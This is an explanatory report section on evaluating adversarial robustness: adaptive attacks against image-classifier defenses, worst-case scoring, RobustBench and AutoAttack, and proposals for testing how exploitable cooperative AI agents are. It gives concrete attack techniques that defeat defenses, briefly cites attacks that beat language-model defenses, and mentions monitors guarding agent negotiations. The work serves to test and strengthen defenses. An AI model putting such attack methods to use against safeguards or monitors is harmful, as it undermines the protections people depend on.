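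The attack size is 0.01 for ensemble diversity and 8/255 for the others. Some of these networks resist attack to a degree, but the defense adds little or nothing. The network used with mixup inference scored 42.5% on its own, and ME-Net and the asymmetrical method did worse than ordinary adversarial training. Tramèr and colleagues sent their findings to the groups that proposed the thirteen defenses. One group never replied, and the rest acknowledged that the attacks worked.

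The attacks used known tools. The original evaluation of ensemble diversity had stopped the attack after ten steps. Tripling the step size reduced accuracy from 48% to 26%, and running 250 steps brought it to 10%. Making three attempts per picture lowered it to 7%. A second kind of attack, which starts from a badly altered picture and works back towards the original, reduced accuracy to 0% after a few repeats.

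Some defenses took more thought to break. In the asymmetrical method, a classifier names a class, and a separate detector for that class then accepts or rejects the picture. The paper that introduced the method included an attack designed for it, and Tramèr and colleagues at first expected the defense to hold. But after fooling the classifier, the attack targeted the detectors for all the wrong classes at once, although only the detector for the named class mattered. This wasted much of the change the attack was allowed to make to the picture. Targeting one class at a time lowered robust accuracy from 55% to 37% for the generative version and from 30% to 11% for another version.

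They conclude from cases like this that nobody can automate adaptive attacks. No single strategy would have broken all thirteen defenses, because each attack depended on working out which part of the defense mattered and what the attack should aim for. Many authors had tested a new defense with an attack adapted to an earlier one. The ME-Net paper borrowed a technique for computing gradients through a preprocessing step, but did not average over the defense's randomness at each step of the attack.

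The thirteen cases show that no fixed attack recipe available in 2020 was enough, but not that no program could ever study a defense and design an attack for it. Tramèr and colleagues also chose defenses that illustrate different ideas, which made a single strategy less likely to work on all of them. Because of that selection, thirteen out of thirteen is not an estimate of how often published defenses fail. Evaluators still find automatic attacks useful for comparing many networks. One example is AutoAttack, the set of four attacks used to measure Bartoldson and colleagues' 73.71% robust accuracy.

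An evaluator could make a mistake similar to the one about the detectors by training an exploiter to make tit-for-tat's total as low as possible. The exploiter would learn to defect in every round, which earns it less than cooperating would. The evaluator would then conclude that exploiting tit-for-tat brings no gain, and would miss the small gain from defecting only in the last round. More training would not help, because the exploiter already makes tit-for-tat's total as low as possible.

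Later papers report similar results. *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* (2022) notes that most defenses eventually proved ineffective against stronger attacks. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) re-tested twelve defenses for language models. Its attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them, though most of the original evaluations had reported attack success rates near zero. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues, 2026) still describes robustness as largely unsolved for models that read images.

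### Scoring by the worst attack on each input

Suppose an evaluator tries two attacks on ten pictures that the classifier gets right when they are unaltered. The first attack fools it on pictures 1 to 3 and the second on pictures 4 to 6. Each attack leaves 70% accuracy, so reporting the worse of the two averages gives 70%. But an attacker who has both can fool the classifier on six pictures, so the actual accuracy is 40%.

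Athalye and colleagues and Carlini and colleagues therefore recommend taking the worst result for each picture first and averaging afterwards. Write *f*(*a*(*x*)) = 1 if the classifier is still right after attack *a* on picture *x*, and 0 if it is wrong:

robust accuracy ≤ mean over *x* of [min over *a* of *f*(*a*(*x*))] ≤ min over *a* of [mean over *x* of *f*(*a*(*x*))]

The middle quantity is the recommended score. It can never be higher than the right one, so it is the tighter upper bound. Carlini and colleagues add that the two are often close in practice, because one attack tends to dominate. The rule also prevents authors from claiming that one defense is better against attack X and another against attack Y, a comparison that is of little use if X is strong and Y is weak.

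The rule works for classifiers because the attacker sees the picture before choosing what to do to it. The nearest equivalent in a test of cooperation is a situation that the exploiter can recognise before it acts, such as the payoffs or its role in the game. Suppose one exploiter gains 6 points in the first of two games and nothing in the second, while another gains nothing in the first and 4 in the second. A partner that can tell which game it is in can use the right exploiter each time and average 5, while one that can't has to commit to a single exploiter and averages at most 3. Which figure to report depends on whether the threat model allows the partner to recognise the game.

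### Agents that act at random

The worst-case rule needs more care when the system under test gives different answers to the same input. Tramèr and colleagues tested a classifier that draws random numbers each time it runs, and it misclassified some unaltered test pictures 5 to 10% of the time. When they tried a few thousand random changes per picture, its accuracy on handwritten digits fell below 50%, mostly because of the classifier's own randomness. An attacker could submit the same picture repeatedly until the classifier made a mistake. With a 5% error rate, a hundred submissions produce at least one mistake 99.4% of the time.

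Those mistakes count if an attacker can keep trying until it succeeds. An exploiter usually can't, because it also keeps the payoffs from its unlucky games. The evaluator therefore needs the exploiter's average payoff, which it has to estimate from a limited number of games. Picking the highest of several estimates makes the agent look more exploitable than it is.

An agent that flips a fair coin in every round of the ten-round prisoner's dilemma shows the size of this bias. The best response is to defect every time, which earns 5 or 1 points per round with equal probability and averages 30 points a game. A copy of the agent would average 22.5 against it, so the true exploitability is 7.5. If an evaluator trains twenty exploiters that all learn to defect every time, and each plays ten games, each measured average has a standard error of 2 points around the true average of 30. The highest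 of the twenty will be about 33.7 on average, giving a measured gain of 11.2 instead of 7.5.

Choosing the best exploiter separately for each situation overstates the gain even more. Suppose each exploiter's ten games use ten different wordings of the rules, and the agent ignores the differences in wording. If the evaluator takes the highest of the twenty scores for each wording and then averages them, the result is about 41.5. The reported gain is then 19, more than twice the true figure, from the same 200 games.

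Both of these calculations overstate what should be a lower bound on exploitability from a finite set of exploiters. The evaluator can fix this by choosing the exploiter on one set of games and scoring it on a fresh set. In the example, the chosen exploiter averages 30 on the fresh games, apart from ordinary sampling error, which falls to 0.2 points after 1,000 games. If luck led the evaluator to choose a slightly weaker exploiter, the fresh score is a little low on average, which is acceptable for a lower bound. Scores from the exploiter's training can't serve as the fresh set, because training also favours whatever happened to do well. For per-situation scoring, the evaluator can use the first set to pair exploiters with situations, but has to score every pairing on the second. The self-play total also needs enough games, because any error in it carries over fully to the gain.

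None of this affects tit-for-tat or the tester. Both always respond to the same moves in the same way, so one game against an exploiter with a fixed plan gives the exploiter's exact score.

### Five signs of a weak attack

Athalye and colleagues list five results that should make an evaluator suspect that the attack is faulty. Most of them come from comparing two attacks, one of which can do everything the other can. If the more capable attack does worse, something has gone wrong with it.

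Attacks that take many steps should beat attacks that take one. When they don't, the longer attack has probably become stuck. Similarly, an exploiter with more training should earn at least as much as one with less, and a trained exploiter should at least match a simple rule. Against the poker agent that always called, Timbers and colleagues' trained exploiter won less than the simple search, so an evaluator could have seen that it fell short of the maximum without knowing what the maximum was. For agents that act at random, the difference is meaningful only if it exceeds the sampling error.

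Another sign is that attackers without access to the network do better than attackers with full access. In the original evaluation of thermometer encoding with adversarial training, pictures designed to fool a different network reduced accuracy to 67%, while attacking the network directly reduced it only to 80%. Exploiters can also have different levels of access to an agent. An exploiter may only be able to play against the agent, or it may be able to restart the agent from any point in a game or read its code. Extra access can't reduce what an exploiter can earn, because the exploiter can ignore it. If an exploiter that reads the code earns less than one that only plays, the evaluator hasn't made good use of the code.

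Random guessing should not succeed where a designed attack fails. For images, Athalye and colleagues suggest trying 100,000 or more random changes within the limit. In the ten-round game, the evaluator can play random sequences of moves, which would quickly show that tit-for-tat's best exploiter is a poor test of the first-round tester. If the agent acts at random, the evaluator should replay the best sequence in fresh games, because the highest of thousands of noisy scores will be high partly by chance.

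An attack on a classifier should succeed more often when larger pixel changes are allowed, and it is cause for suspicion if its success stops rising. In a game, an evaluator can instead vary how many times the exploiter may defect. Against the tester, each defection up to the ninth is worth 2 more points, so the gain rises from 2 to 18. Against tit-for-tat, the gain is 2 for one defection and stays at 2 however many more are allowed. A gain that stops rising is therefore no cause for suspicion in a game, but a larger allowance should still never reduce the gain, because the exploiter need not use it.

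The remaining sign has no counterpart. A working attack with no limit on changes must defeat every classifier, since it can replace the picture altogether. Carlini and colleagues point out that changing each pixel value by up to 0.5 is already enough to turn any picture solid grey, so a working attack of that size must leave the classifier doing no better than guessing. The paper on error-correcting codes reported nearly 40% accuracy at that size and presented the falling curve as evidence that its defense was genuine. Tramèr and colleagues took the same figure as proof that the attack was failing.

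No partner can gain anything from an agent that always defects, however much the partner knows or trains. An exploiter that gains nothing may therefore be weak, or the agent may have nothing to exploit, and playing that agent for longer won't show which. The evaluator can instead calibrate the exploiter on agents whose exploitability is already known. Carlini and colleagues similarly recommend first checking that a new attack succeeds against defenses that others have broken or networks made vulnerable on purpose. In the ten-round game, a good method should find the gains already calculated for the four agents. A method that finds the full gain against the agent that always cooperates but only 2 points against the tester can't plan past the first move.

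Exact values are rarely available in larger games, but an evaluator can plant a weakness in a copy of the agent under test. For example, one copy might cooperate unconditionally after a particular three-move opening, and other copies after openings of six or twelve moves. The evaluator knows each opening and can measure how much a player gains by using it, which sets the minimum the exploiter should gain. The longest opening the exploiter finds gives some idea of how well hidden a weakness can be before the test misses it. This would be especially useful when the exploiter is a language model instructed to take advantage of others, as in *Welfare Diplomacy*, because a small gain could just mean that the model is bad at exploiting. This calibration is limited because evaluators can only plant the kinds of weakness they think of.

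### A defense that passes all five checks

Athalye and colleagues warned that their list of five signs might not cover every case, but many later authors treated it as a test to pass and claimed genuine robustness if none appeared. *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (Popovic, Paudel and colleagues, 2022) presents a counterexample, parametric noise injection, which is a defense that adds random noise inside the network and learns how much to add. The researchers who proposed this defense had checked for all five signs and found none.

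Popovic and colleagues trained networks with and without the noise on 100 classes from ImageNet. They ran a standard ten-step attack on each network, then attacked the noisy ones again while averaging the gradient over 25 random draws at each step. The results for one version, with changes of up to 4/255, were as follows.

| Network | Clean accuracy | Standard attack | Attack averaged over the noise |
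|---|---|---|---|
| Without noise | 78.12% | 50.94% | Not needed |
| With noise | 82.54% | 60.38% | 42.62% |

Under the standard attack, the noise appears to add more than 9 points of robustness. When the attack accounts for the noise, the noisy network is about 8 points worse than the plain one. The same reversal occurred in all sixteen noisy networks tested, across two network designs and two attack sizes. The re-test relied on the original paper's report that the defense passes the checks and did not repeat them on its own networks, so the counterexample combines two sets of experiments. This is a minor reservation because the reversal is so consistent.

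They recommend adding the averaged attack to the checks, but acknowledge that even the longer list may miss some cases. Each of the five signs appears when one attack does better than it should relative to another, so none appears if every attack fails for the same reason. The same can happen with exploiters. If an agent's weakness lies behind a twenty-move opening, exploiters with little or much training, with or without private copies of the agent, may all miss the opening and gain nothing. Their results would agree, so none of the signs would appear. To discover that the exploiters miss such weaknesses, the evaluator would have to plant one behind an opening of that length and see them fail to find it.

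## Shared leaderboards and comparisons across many models

Designing a separate attack for each defense takes so much expert time that nobody does it for a hundred networks. To compare that many, researchers need a standard test that runs without adjustment. RobustBench, the leaderboard that Croce and colleagues launched in 2020, combines such a test with a public record of any stronger attacks that people find later.

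Croce and colleagues explain that earlier projects had only part of this. Competitions in 2017 and 2018 had deadlines, so they captured only the best defenses at the time. The website robust-ml.org ran no attacks of its own and relied on outsiders to submit evaluations, which they did too rarely. DEEPSEC ran many attacks but reported average performance across them instead of the worst case.

### What the columns record

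RobustBench keeps separate leaderboards for different datasets and attack limits. In April 2026, the CIFAR-10 leaderboard with an attack limit of 8/255 listed 98 robust networks and one ordinary network for comparison. These are some of its rows.

| Rank | Entry | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy under AutoAttack | Best known robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Bartoldson and colleagues' network | 93.68% | 73.71% | 73.71% |
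| 2 | The same network with MeanSparse added | 93.60% | 75.28% | 73.10% |
| 6 | MixedNUTS, which mixes several networks | 95.19% | 70.08% | 69.71% |
| 16 | Older network with a "neural ODE" block added | 93.73% | 71.28% | 64.20% |
| 79 | Adversarial training as published in 2018 | 87.14% | 44.04% | 44.04% |
| 92 | Network trained for certification | 44.73% | 32.64% | 32.64% |
| 94 | k-winners-take-all | 79.28% | 18.50% | 7.40% |
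| 99 | Ordinary network | 94.78% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The leaderboard ranks models by best known robust accuracy, which is the lowest accuracy under any recorded attack. Every attack gives an upper bound on robust accuracy, so the lowest figure is the closest to the true value. A note under the entry names the attack that produced it. For the network in row 92, another note gives a certified accuracy of 32.24%, which is a lower bound, so its true robust accuracy lies within the 0.4 points between the two bounds.

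Another column flags AutoAttack results that may be unreliable. The others give the network's architecture, where it was published and whether it learned from extra data, which tends to raise both accuracies. The extra-data column doesn't cover every advantage of this kind, since the top network trained on 300 million synthetic pictures that are mentioned only in a note.

### AutoAttack

In *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, Croce and Hein (2020) introduced AutoAttack, a set of four attacks with fixed settings. They created it because even papers that tried to follow the 2019 guidelines could get their evaluations wrong. They blamed these errors on the lack of a test that works without tuning for each new defense.

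APGD-CE takes 100 steps in directions that raise the network's error. It starts with large steps, and when progress stalls, it halves the step size and resumes from the best altered picture so far. It measures error with cross-entropy. When a network is almost certain of its answer, the slope of this measure is so small that the computer rounds it to zero. Croce and Hein found a network where this had happened for nearly every pixel value. Dividing all the network's class scores by the same constant changed none of its answers but made the attack far more effective.

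The second attack, targeted APGD-DLR, takes the same kind of steps but uses a different measure, the gap between the correct class's score and a wrong class's score divided by the spread among the highest scores. Multiplying every score by ten leaves this ratio unchanged, so a very confident network gains no protection. The attack also targets nine wrong classes one at a time, which covers every wrong class in CIFAR-10.

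FAB searches for the smallest change that produces a different answer and succeeds if that change is within the limit. Square Attack tries up to 5,000 random changes per picture and keeps those that help, judging only by the network's output scores and using no gradients. The table shows how well each attack does alone on three networks.

| Attack | Adversarial training (87.14% clean) | Network with vanishing slopes (81.30% clean) | k-winners-take-all (79.28% clean) |
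|---|---|---|---|
| APGD-CE | 44.75% | 79.67% | 39.99% |
| Targeted APGD-DLR | 44.28% | 41.16% | 32.34% |
| Targeted FAB | 44.75% | 40.73% | 79.28% |
| Square Attack | 53.10% | 47.99% | 20.44% |
| All four, worst result per picture | 44.04% | 40.22% | 18.50% |
| Original paper's figure | 47.04% | 43.17% | 52.4% |

APGD-CE fails almost completely on the second network and FAB fails completely on the third, but at least one other attack works in each case. Using attacks that search in different ways is therefore more useful than running one attack for longer.

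RobustBench runs the four attacks in sequence, each only on the pictures that the previous attacks failed to change the network's answer on. In a small example from the documentation for RobustBench's software, a network classifies 46 pictures correctly, for a clean accuracy of 92%. The first attack fools it on 19 of them, which lowers the accuracy to 54% and leaves 27 pictures for the next attack. A picture fails if any attack succeeds, so skipping those that have already failed saves time while still scoring each picture by its worst result, as the guidelines recommend.

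The shortcut does not suit games, because an exploiter's gain can be small or large. One exploiter may gain 2 points from an agent and another 18 in the same game, as happened with the first-round tester. Evaluators therefore have to run every exploiter on every game, even if an earlier one has already succeeded.

Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 networks without random components from recent defense papers. Accuracy under AutoAttack was lower than the original paper had reported for all but one network. The difference exceeded 10 percentage points for 13 networks and 30 points for eight. For the one exception, accuracy under AutoAttack was 0.03 points higher than in the original evaluation, which had used far more computation. Because the sample was large and AutoAttack's settings were the same throughout, these results are strong evidence that published scores of the time were too high.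 They don't show that AutoAttack's own scores are right. Croce and Hein describe AutoAttack as a minimal test for any new defense, not the ultimate attack.

### Re-runs, outside attacks and shared models

RobustBench's maintainers run AutoAttack themselves instead of copying scores from papers. Anyone who submits a defense must have a public paper and give the maintainers the trained network, but they don't have to release the network publicly. The maintainers may temporarily list an entry without the network, but they mark it as unverified and can remove it.

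Outsiders can submit results from stronger attacks to RobustBench, and its maintainers run some of their own. On the k-winners-take-all network, Square Attack lowered accuracy by more than 10 points after the three gradient-based attacks had finished. Such a drop is one sign that the earlier attacks were weak, so the maintainers suspected that the gradients were misleading. They repeated Square Attack from 30 random starting points, and accuracy fell from 18.50% to 7.40%. The RobustBench page from around the end of 2020 had a single column for robust accuracy and still listed 18.50% for this network.

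The case led to the automatic warning, which appears whenever Square Attack lowers accuracy by more than 0.2 points after the other three attacks have run. The column reads "unknown" for many older entries.

The maintainers also publish a collection of trained networks called the Model Zoo, which held more than 80 when Croce and colleagues described it. Researchers had previously tested new attacks mostly on two well-known networks per dataset, and some attacks may have become specialised to those networks. On one of them, the best attack beat the second-best by only 0.03 points. A larger collection makes it easier to tell whether a new attack is better in general. It also helps people automate the choice of attacks. *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022) describes a program that assembles its own sets of attacks from AutoAttack's components.

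### Entry restrictions

RobustBench accepts only classifiers that meet three conditions, each of which excludes a kind of defense that often stops standard attacks without making the network more robust:

- The network's gradients must generally not be zero. This excludes defenses such as thermometer encoding, which round the input to fixed levels.
- The network must always give the same output for the same input.
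- The network must not solve an optimization problem each time it classifies a picture, because computing gradients through that process is very difficult or expensive.

Croce and colleagues acknowledge that the restrictions may bias the leaderboard. They consider reliable scores more important than accepting every defense, and plan to lift the restrictions if good standard tests become available.

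Copying the rule against randomness literally would exclude most AI agents built on language models, because a language model usually chooses each word by sampling from a probability distribution. It may therefore cooperate in one game and defect in the next after receiving identical text. An evaluator could remove the randomness by always taking the most likely word, but that would change the agent being tested, which can matter a great deal in games such as matching pennies. In that game, each player shows heads or tails, and one player wins if the coins match while the other wins if they differ. An agent that chooses heads or tails with equal probability breaks even on average against any opponent, whereas a deterministic agent loses every round to an opponent that knows its rule.

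The reasons for the rule against random defenses are also weaker for games. Random networks produce noisy gradients, but an exploiter can learn from payoffs without computing gradients through the agent. Robust accuracy needs a different definition when the answer varies between runs, but exploitability is already defined by average payoffs. Croce and Hein did test random defenses, averaging each gradient over 20 draws and each result over five runs. All nine results were lower than reported, seven by more than 10 points. A cooperation leaderboard could therefore admit agents that sample their outputs, provided it scores each exploiter on enough fresh games.

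The rule against optimization would exclude any agent that searches ahead before it moves. The problem with such agents is different here. They slow down an exploiter's training, because the exploiter needs many practice games and has to wait for the agent to search in each one. A limit on computation per move would address that directly. Agents that keep learning from game to game need another rule, which is that the evaluator can reset them to a fixed starting state. Otherwise, the agent may have changed by the time the exploiter plays its scored games.

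### Defenses that work only against the standard attack

A standard test also gives researchers a fixed target. If many groups try changes to a network and publish those that raise its AutoAttack score, some of the published changes will only interfere with AutoAttack without making the network more robust, even if nobody intends this. Several leaderboard entries add a component to a network that is itself on the leaderboard, so the component's effect is easy to see. The CIFAR-100 row comes from RobustBench's separate leaderboard for that dataset, which has 100 classes.

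| Added component | Dataset | Original network, best known | With component, AutoAttack | With component, best known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MeanSparse | CIFAR-10 | 73.71% | 75.28% | 73.10% |
| MeanSparse | CIFAR-10 | 71.07% | 72.08% | 68.94% |
| Neural ODE block | CIFAR-10 | 66.56% | 71.28% | 64.20% |
| MeanSparse | CIFAR-100 | 42.66% | 44.78% | 42.25% |

Each component appears to help against AutoAttack, but the gain disappears under a better attack. For MeanSparse, that attack computed gradients through a substitute for the added component, the technique that Athalye and colleagues used against thermometer encoding and PixelDefend. For the neural ODE block, the attack altered pictures to fool the original network and then tried them on the modified one. These results remove the evidence that the components help, but differences of half a point are too small to show that they do harm,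 since the original networks may also have undiscovered weaknesses.

The automatic warning doesn't catch all such cases. It depends on Square Attack outperforming the gradient-based attacks, and RobustBench lists the MeanSparse networks without a warning.

The two robust accuracies differ for 16 of the 98 robust networks on the CIFAR-10 leaderboard, and by more than a percentage point for only four. The other 82 AutoAttack scores may still be inaccurate, because the two figures are equal whether experts tried and failed to find a better attack or nobody tried. A cooperation leaderboard could distinguish these cases by also recording unsuccessful attempts and the number of training games each exploiter used.

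### Whether the standard attack is too strong

In *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?*, Lorenz, Straßel and colleagues (2022) make the opposite complaint, that AutoAttack with a limit of 8/255 is an unrealistic test because it changes images so much that a simple detector can spot the altered ones.

The researchers attacked an ordinary network and used the results to train a detector that tells altered pictures from normal ones. The detector uses a Fourier transform to break each picture into coarse and fine patterns, then classifies the picture by the strength of each pattern. An attack counts as successful only if it fools the network and escapes detection. On CIFAR-10, AutoAttack fooled the network on every picture, but one version of the detector caught all of the altered pictures. The same version missed 53% of the pictures altered by the DeepFool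 attack and 43% of those altered by Carlini and Wagner's attack.

Detection was weaker on small ImageNet pictures, missing 11% of AutoAttack's changes at 32 × 32 pixels and about 4% at 64 × 64. Lorenz and colleagues conclude that results on small pictures may not apply to larger ones, and that an overly strong benchmark might discourage methods with practical value.

The detector results are weaker evidence against RobustBench than they look. The detector learned from pictures that AutoAttack had altered, and AutoAttack did not try to avoid detection. An attacker who knew about the detector could try to fool both parts of the system. The detector's reported score also implies that it wrongly rejected about 8% of unaltered CIFAR-10 pictures, assuming the test had equal numbers of altered and unaltered ones.

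The choice of an undefended network matters too. DeepFool looks for the smallest change that alters the network's classification, which can be tiny on an ordinary network. It would have to make larger changes on a robust network, and these may be easier to detect.

The objection also assumes a different purpose for the test. RobustBench tests whether any allowed change can fool the classifier, while Lorenz and colleagues ask how often particular attacks would get past a classifier with a detector, which is a reasonable question for someone about to deploy that whole system. Croce and colleagues caution that a good RobustBench score does not guarantee safety in a real deployment, because the benchmark's limits on allowed changes may not represent all realistic threats. For an AI agent, the equivalent of a detector might be a monitor that ends suspicious negotiations. An evaluator can include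 the monitor in the system under test, provided the exploiter knows about it and the report counts the honest partners whose negotiations it ends.

### The missing baseline

A robust network's clean accuracy is hard to judge without knowing what its accuracy would have been with ordinary training. *VanillaBench*, a single-author preprint from July 2026, adds this comparison for 186 robust networks from RobustBench. For each one, it uses the published accuracy of an ordinarily trained network with the same architecture, or with a similar architecture if there is no published figure. The "overall limit" in the table restricts the total size of the change to an image instead of the change to each pixel.

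| Dataset and attack limit | Robust networks | Mean clean accuracy | Mean robust accuracy | Gap to matched ordinary networks | Gap, exact matches only | Gap to best ordinary network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 per pixel value | 98 | 87.49% | 53.44% | 7.59 points | 7.92 | 12.01 |
| CIFAR-10, overall limit of 0.5 | 20 | 91.79% | 76.36% | 3.50 points | 4.04 | 7.71 |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 per pixel value | 38 | 66.61% | 32.12% | 17.47 points | 13.96 | 29.47 |
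| ImageNet, 4/255 per pixel value | 30 | 73.12% | 46.69% | 8.52 points | 8.52 | 17.88 |

The mean gap to matched networks ranges from 3.5 to 17.5 points. Of the 184 matches, 94 use a similar architecture instead of the same one. With exact matches only, the range narrows to 4 to 14 points, though the CIFAR-100 figure is then based on only ten networks.

Some of the preprint's figure captions don't match its tables or text. One caption gives the gap for exactly matched CIFAR-10 networks as 4.8 to 7.8 points, but the table gives 2.18 to 15.76. Another gives the highest robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 as 64%, but the text reports a network with 75.28%. The tables and the leaderboard support the wider ranges.

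The network with MeanSparse has a clean accuracy of 93.6% and a robust accuracy of 75.28% under AutoAttack. *VanillaBench* calls it the most robust CIFAR-10 network because the paper uses AutoAttack scores. The network ranks second by best known robust accuracy, at 73.10%. Using AutoAttack scores instead hardly affects the clean-accuracy gaps, but it shows how easily an outdated score stays in use once other people have copied it from a leaderboard.

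Even for a single architecture, the baseline accuracy depends on how the network was trained. *VanillaBench* uses 96.0% as the ordinary accuracy of WideResNet-28-10, a common design, on CIFAR-10. RobustBench's own ordinary network has the same design and scores 94.78%, and Lorenz and colleagues trained one to only 87%. A robust WideResNet-28-10 on the leaderboard has a clean accuracy of 92.44%, which is 3.6 points below the *VanillaBench* figure, 2.3 below RobustBench's and about 5 above Lorenz and colleagues'. It was also trained on 20 million synthetic images, so even the first two differences reflect more than adversarial training. The most accurate way to measure how much clean accuracy is lost to robustness would be to train the ordinary and robust versions with the same data and settings.

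*VanillaBench* reports clean and robust accuracy separately, on the grounds that any single score would hide information. *Beyond Accuracy* (Hesse, Bağcı and colleagues, 2025) measures 326 networks on nine qualities, including accuracy, robustness to attacks and number of parameters, and combines them in a score whose weights users can adjust. The separate results show, for example, that adversarial training improved robustness but made accuracy less even across classes. The combined score can help someone who already knows what matters to them, but it gives no common ranking for people with different priorities.

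Hesse and colleagues also divide accuracy under attack by clean accuracy. A classifier that always gives the same answer would have a perfect ratio of 100%, while Bartoldson and colleagues' network would have 79%. The combined score counts clean accuracy separately, so the useless classifier would not necessarily rank highly overall, but the robustness result alone would mislead a reader.

### Is the loss of accuracy unavoidable?

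The gaps show how much clean accuracy robust models have lost so far, but researchers disagree about whether they have to lose any. *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (2018) proves that some loss is unavoidable in a simple artificial problem with two classes. Each input has one strong feature that indicates the right class with probability *p*, and many weak features that each carry a little information but together identify the class almost perfectly. An attacker can shift each weak feature slightly, which is enough to make them all point to the wrong class, but cannot reverse the strong feature.

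Suppose *p* is 95%. A classifier that uses only the strong feature is right 95% of the time, with or without an attack. A classifier with 99% clean accuracy is wrong on at most 1% of inputs, so it must follow the weak features in at least four-fifths of the 5% of cases where the strong feature is wrong. After an attack, the weak features are wrong and the strong one is still right on 95% of inputs. The features conflict in the same way as before, so the classifier follows the weak ones just as often, and its robust accuracy is at most 19%. In general, if clean accuracy is 1 − δ, robust accuracy is at most δ*p*/(1 − *p*), which falls to zero as clean accuracy approaches 100%.

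*Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* (2019) divides a classifier's errors under attack into two parts:

robust error = natural error + boundary error

Natural errors are mistakes on unaltered inputs. Boundary errors occur on inputs that the classifier gets right until an attacker pushes them across the boundary to another class. For Bartoldson and colleagues' network, the robust error of 26.29% consists of 6.32% natural error and 19.97% boundary error. The training method TRADES has one term that rewards accuracy and another that pushes the boundary away from the training data. A network trained with it reaches 84.92% clean and 53.08% robust accuracy on RobustBench, compared with 87.14% and 44.04% for the earlier adversarial training. Dividing robust error this way shows how a training method can exchange one kind of error for the other, but it does not by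 itself prove that reducing boundary errors must increase natural ones.

Yang and colleagues argue that the loss is avoidable for real pictures. They found that the classes in four datasets, including CIFAR-10, are well separated, and proved that a robust and fully accurate classifier exists whenever classes are separated in this way. Their classifier uses a function that changes slowly with the input, so a small alteration to a picture can't change its predicted class. They also built demonstration networks that were both accurate and robust on some of the datasets.

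This is consistent with the result for the artificial problem, where the attacker can make an input from one class look like a genuine input from the other, so no classifier can be right about both. Yang and colleagues' measurements suggest that this does not happen with the photographs in their datasets. Their proof leaves open whether a network can learn the right classifier from a limited number of examples. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) concludes that learning it is the main difficulty, and emphasises the amount of training data.

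Pang, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *Robustness and Accuracy Could Be Reconcilable by (Proper) Definition*, trace part of the problem to how researchers define robust error during training. The usual definition compares a network's answer for an altered picture with the right answer for the original. Suppose the correct probability of "cat" is 90% for the original and 70% for a blurrier version within the limit. A network that gives 70% for the blurrier version is right, but under the usual definition, its difference from 90% counts as error. A perfect model therefore does not have the lowest possible error. Pang and colleagues propose comparing each answer with the correct probability for the altered picture.

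Nobody knows those probabilities for real photographs, so they train with an approximation. One of their networks reached 89.01% clean and 63.35% robust accuracy. That was near the top at the time, but its clean accuracy was still well below that of ordinary networks. Changing the definition removes a conflict in the theory but does not close the gap in practice. The new definition also affects the leaderboard less than it affects training, because the leaderboard checks only the most likely class. The definition matters there only if a change within the limit alters the right label, as happened with some of the pictures that Bartoldson and colleagues examined.

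In image classification, the loss of clean accuracy looks more like a limit of current training than something unavoidable. Clean and robust accuracy have both risen on the CIFAR-10 leaderboard, from 87.14% and 44.04% in 2018 to 93.68% and 73.71% in 2024, as researchers used more data and larger networks. Croce and colleagues also found that extra data reduces the tradeoff. But with fixed data and computation, a developer still has to choose how much clean accuracy to give up. The artificial problem shows that for some tasks no amount of data or computation would help, and whether cooperation is such a task depends on the game. In the ten-round prisoner's dilemma, no deterministic agent that cooperates with its copy can reduce an exploiter's gain below 2 points, but when the number of rounds is uncertain, tit-for-tat reduces it to zero.

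### What a cooperation leaderboard could copy

A cooperation leaderboard should report cooperativeness and exploitability in separate columns rather than as a combined score. Suppose a leaderboard for the ten-round game subtracted the exploiter's gain from the agent's self-play total. The first-round tester would score 30 − 18 = 12, and the agent that always defects would score 10. If the leaderboard multiplied the gain by 1.2 first, the tester would score 8.4 and rank below the agent that always defects, even though neither agent had changed. With separate columns, readers can apply their own weights and still see when one agent is better on both measures.

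The columns also need different ways of combining results. RobustBench averages accuracy on its separate leaderboard for common image corruptions because no attacker is choosing the worst case. A cooperation leaderboard could similarly average an agent's results with ordinary partners, while its exploitability column would give the largest gain any exploiter achieved.

A cooperation leaderboard could show the gain of the best known exploiter next to the result from a standard set of exploiters. Outsiders could try to beat that gain by submitting an exploiter itself, which the maintainers would play against the agent in new games before changing the score. This requires an unchanging copy of the agent. Many companies offer language models only as an online service and may update or withdraw them, after which nobody can check the old results. A rule like RobustBench's, which lets developers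 share a network privately with the maintainers, would help. If a developer doesn't share a copy, the leaderboard could mark the entry as unverified and give the date of the last test.

The leaderboard could also adopt RobustBench's automatic warning, flagging an agent when random sequences of moves, or an exploiter that can only play against it, earn more than an exploiter trained with full access. RobustBench's threshold of 0.2 points would be too small for most games, so the warning should require a difference larger than the sampling error. As with MeanSparse, the absence of a warning would not show that the test was strong.

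The third figure worth adding is the cooperativeness of the same agent without its protection against exploitation. The unprotected agent is the counterpart of the ordinary networks in *VanillaBench*, and it may be easier to obtain. If the protection is a written instruction or a separate monitor, the evaluator can remove it and leave everything else unchanged. If the developer trained the protection into the agent, the evaluator needs the version from before that training, or a second version trained on the same data without the protection.

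Both versions of an agent, with and without its protection against exploitation, should play with the same partners, and those partners should sometimes make mistakes. For example, tit-for-tat without retaliation is an agent that always cooperates. Without errors, each version earns 3 points a round with its own copy, so retaliation appears not to lower the score. If both players make rare random errors in a long game, two tit-for-tat players average only 2.25 points a round, while two unconditional cooperators stay close to 3. Retaliation limits an exploiter's gain, but in this case it also lowers the score by about 0.75 points a round between players who both mean to cooperate.

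## Game-playing agents tested by trained opponents

A leaderboard that shows each agent's best known exploiter needs a way to find exploiters in games too large to solve. Researchers in poker, Go and other competitive games freeze an agent, build an opponent to beat it, and report how well that opponent does. They have repeatedly found large weaknesses in agents that hardly anyone could beat in ordinary matches.

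### Local best response in poker

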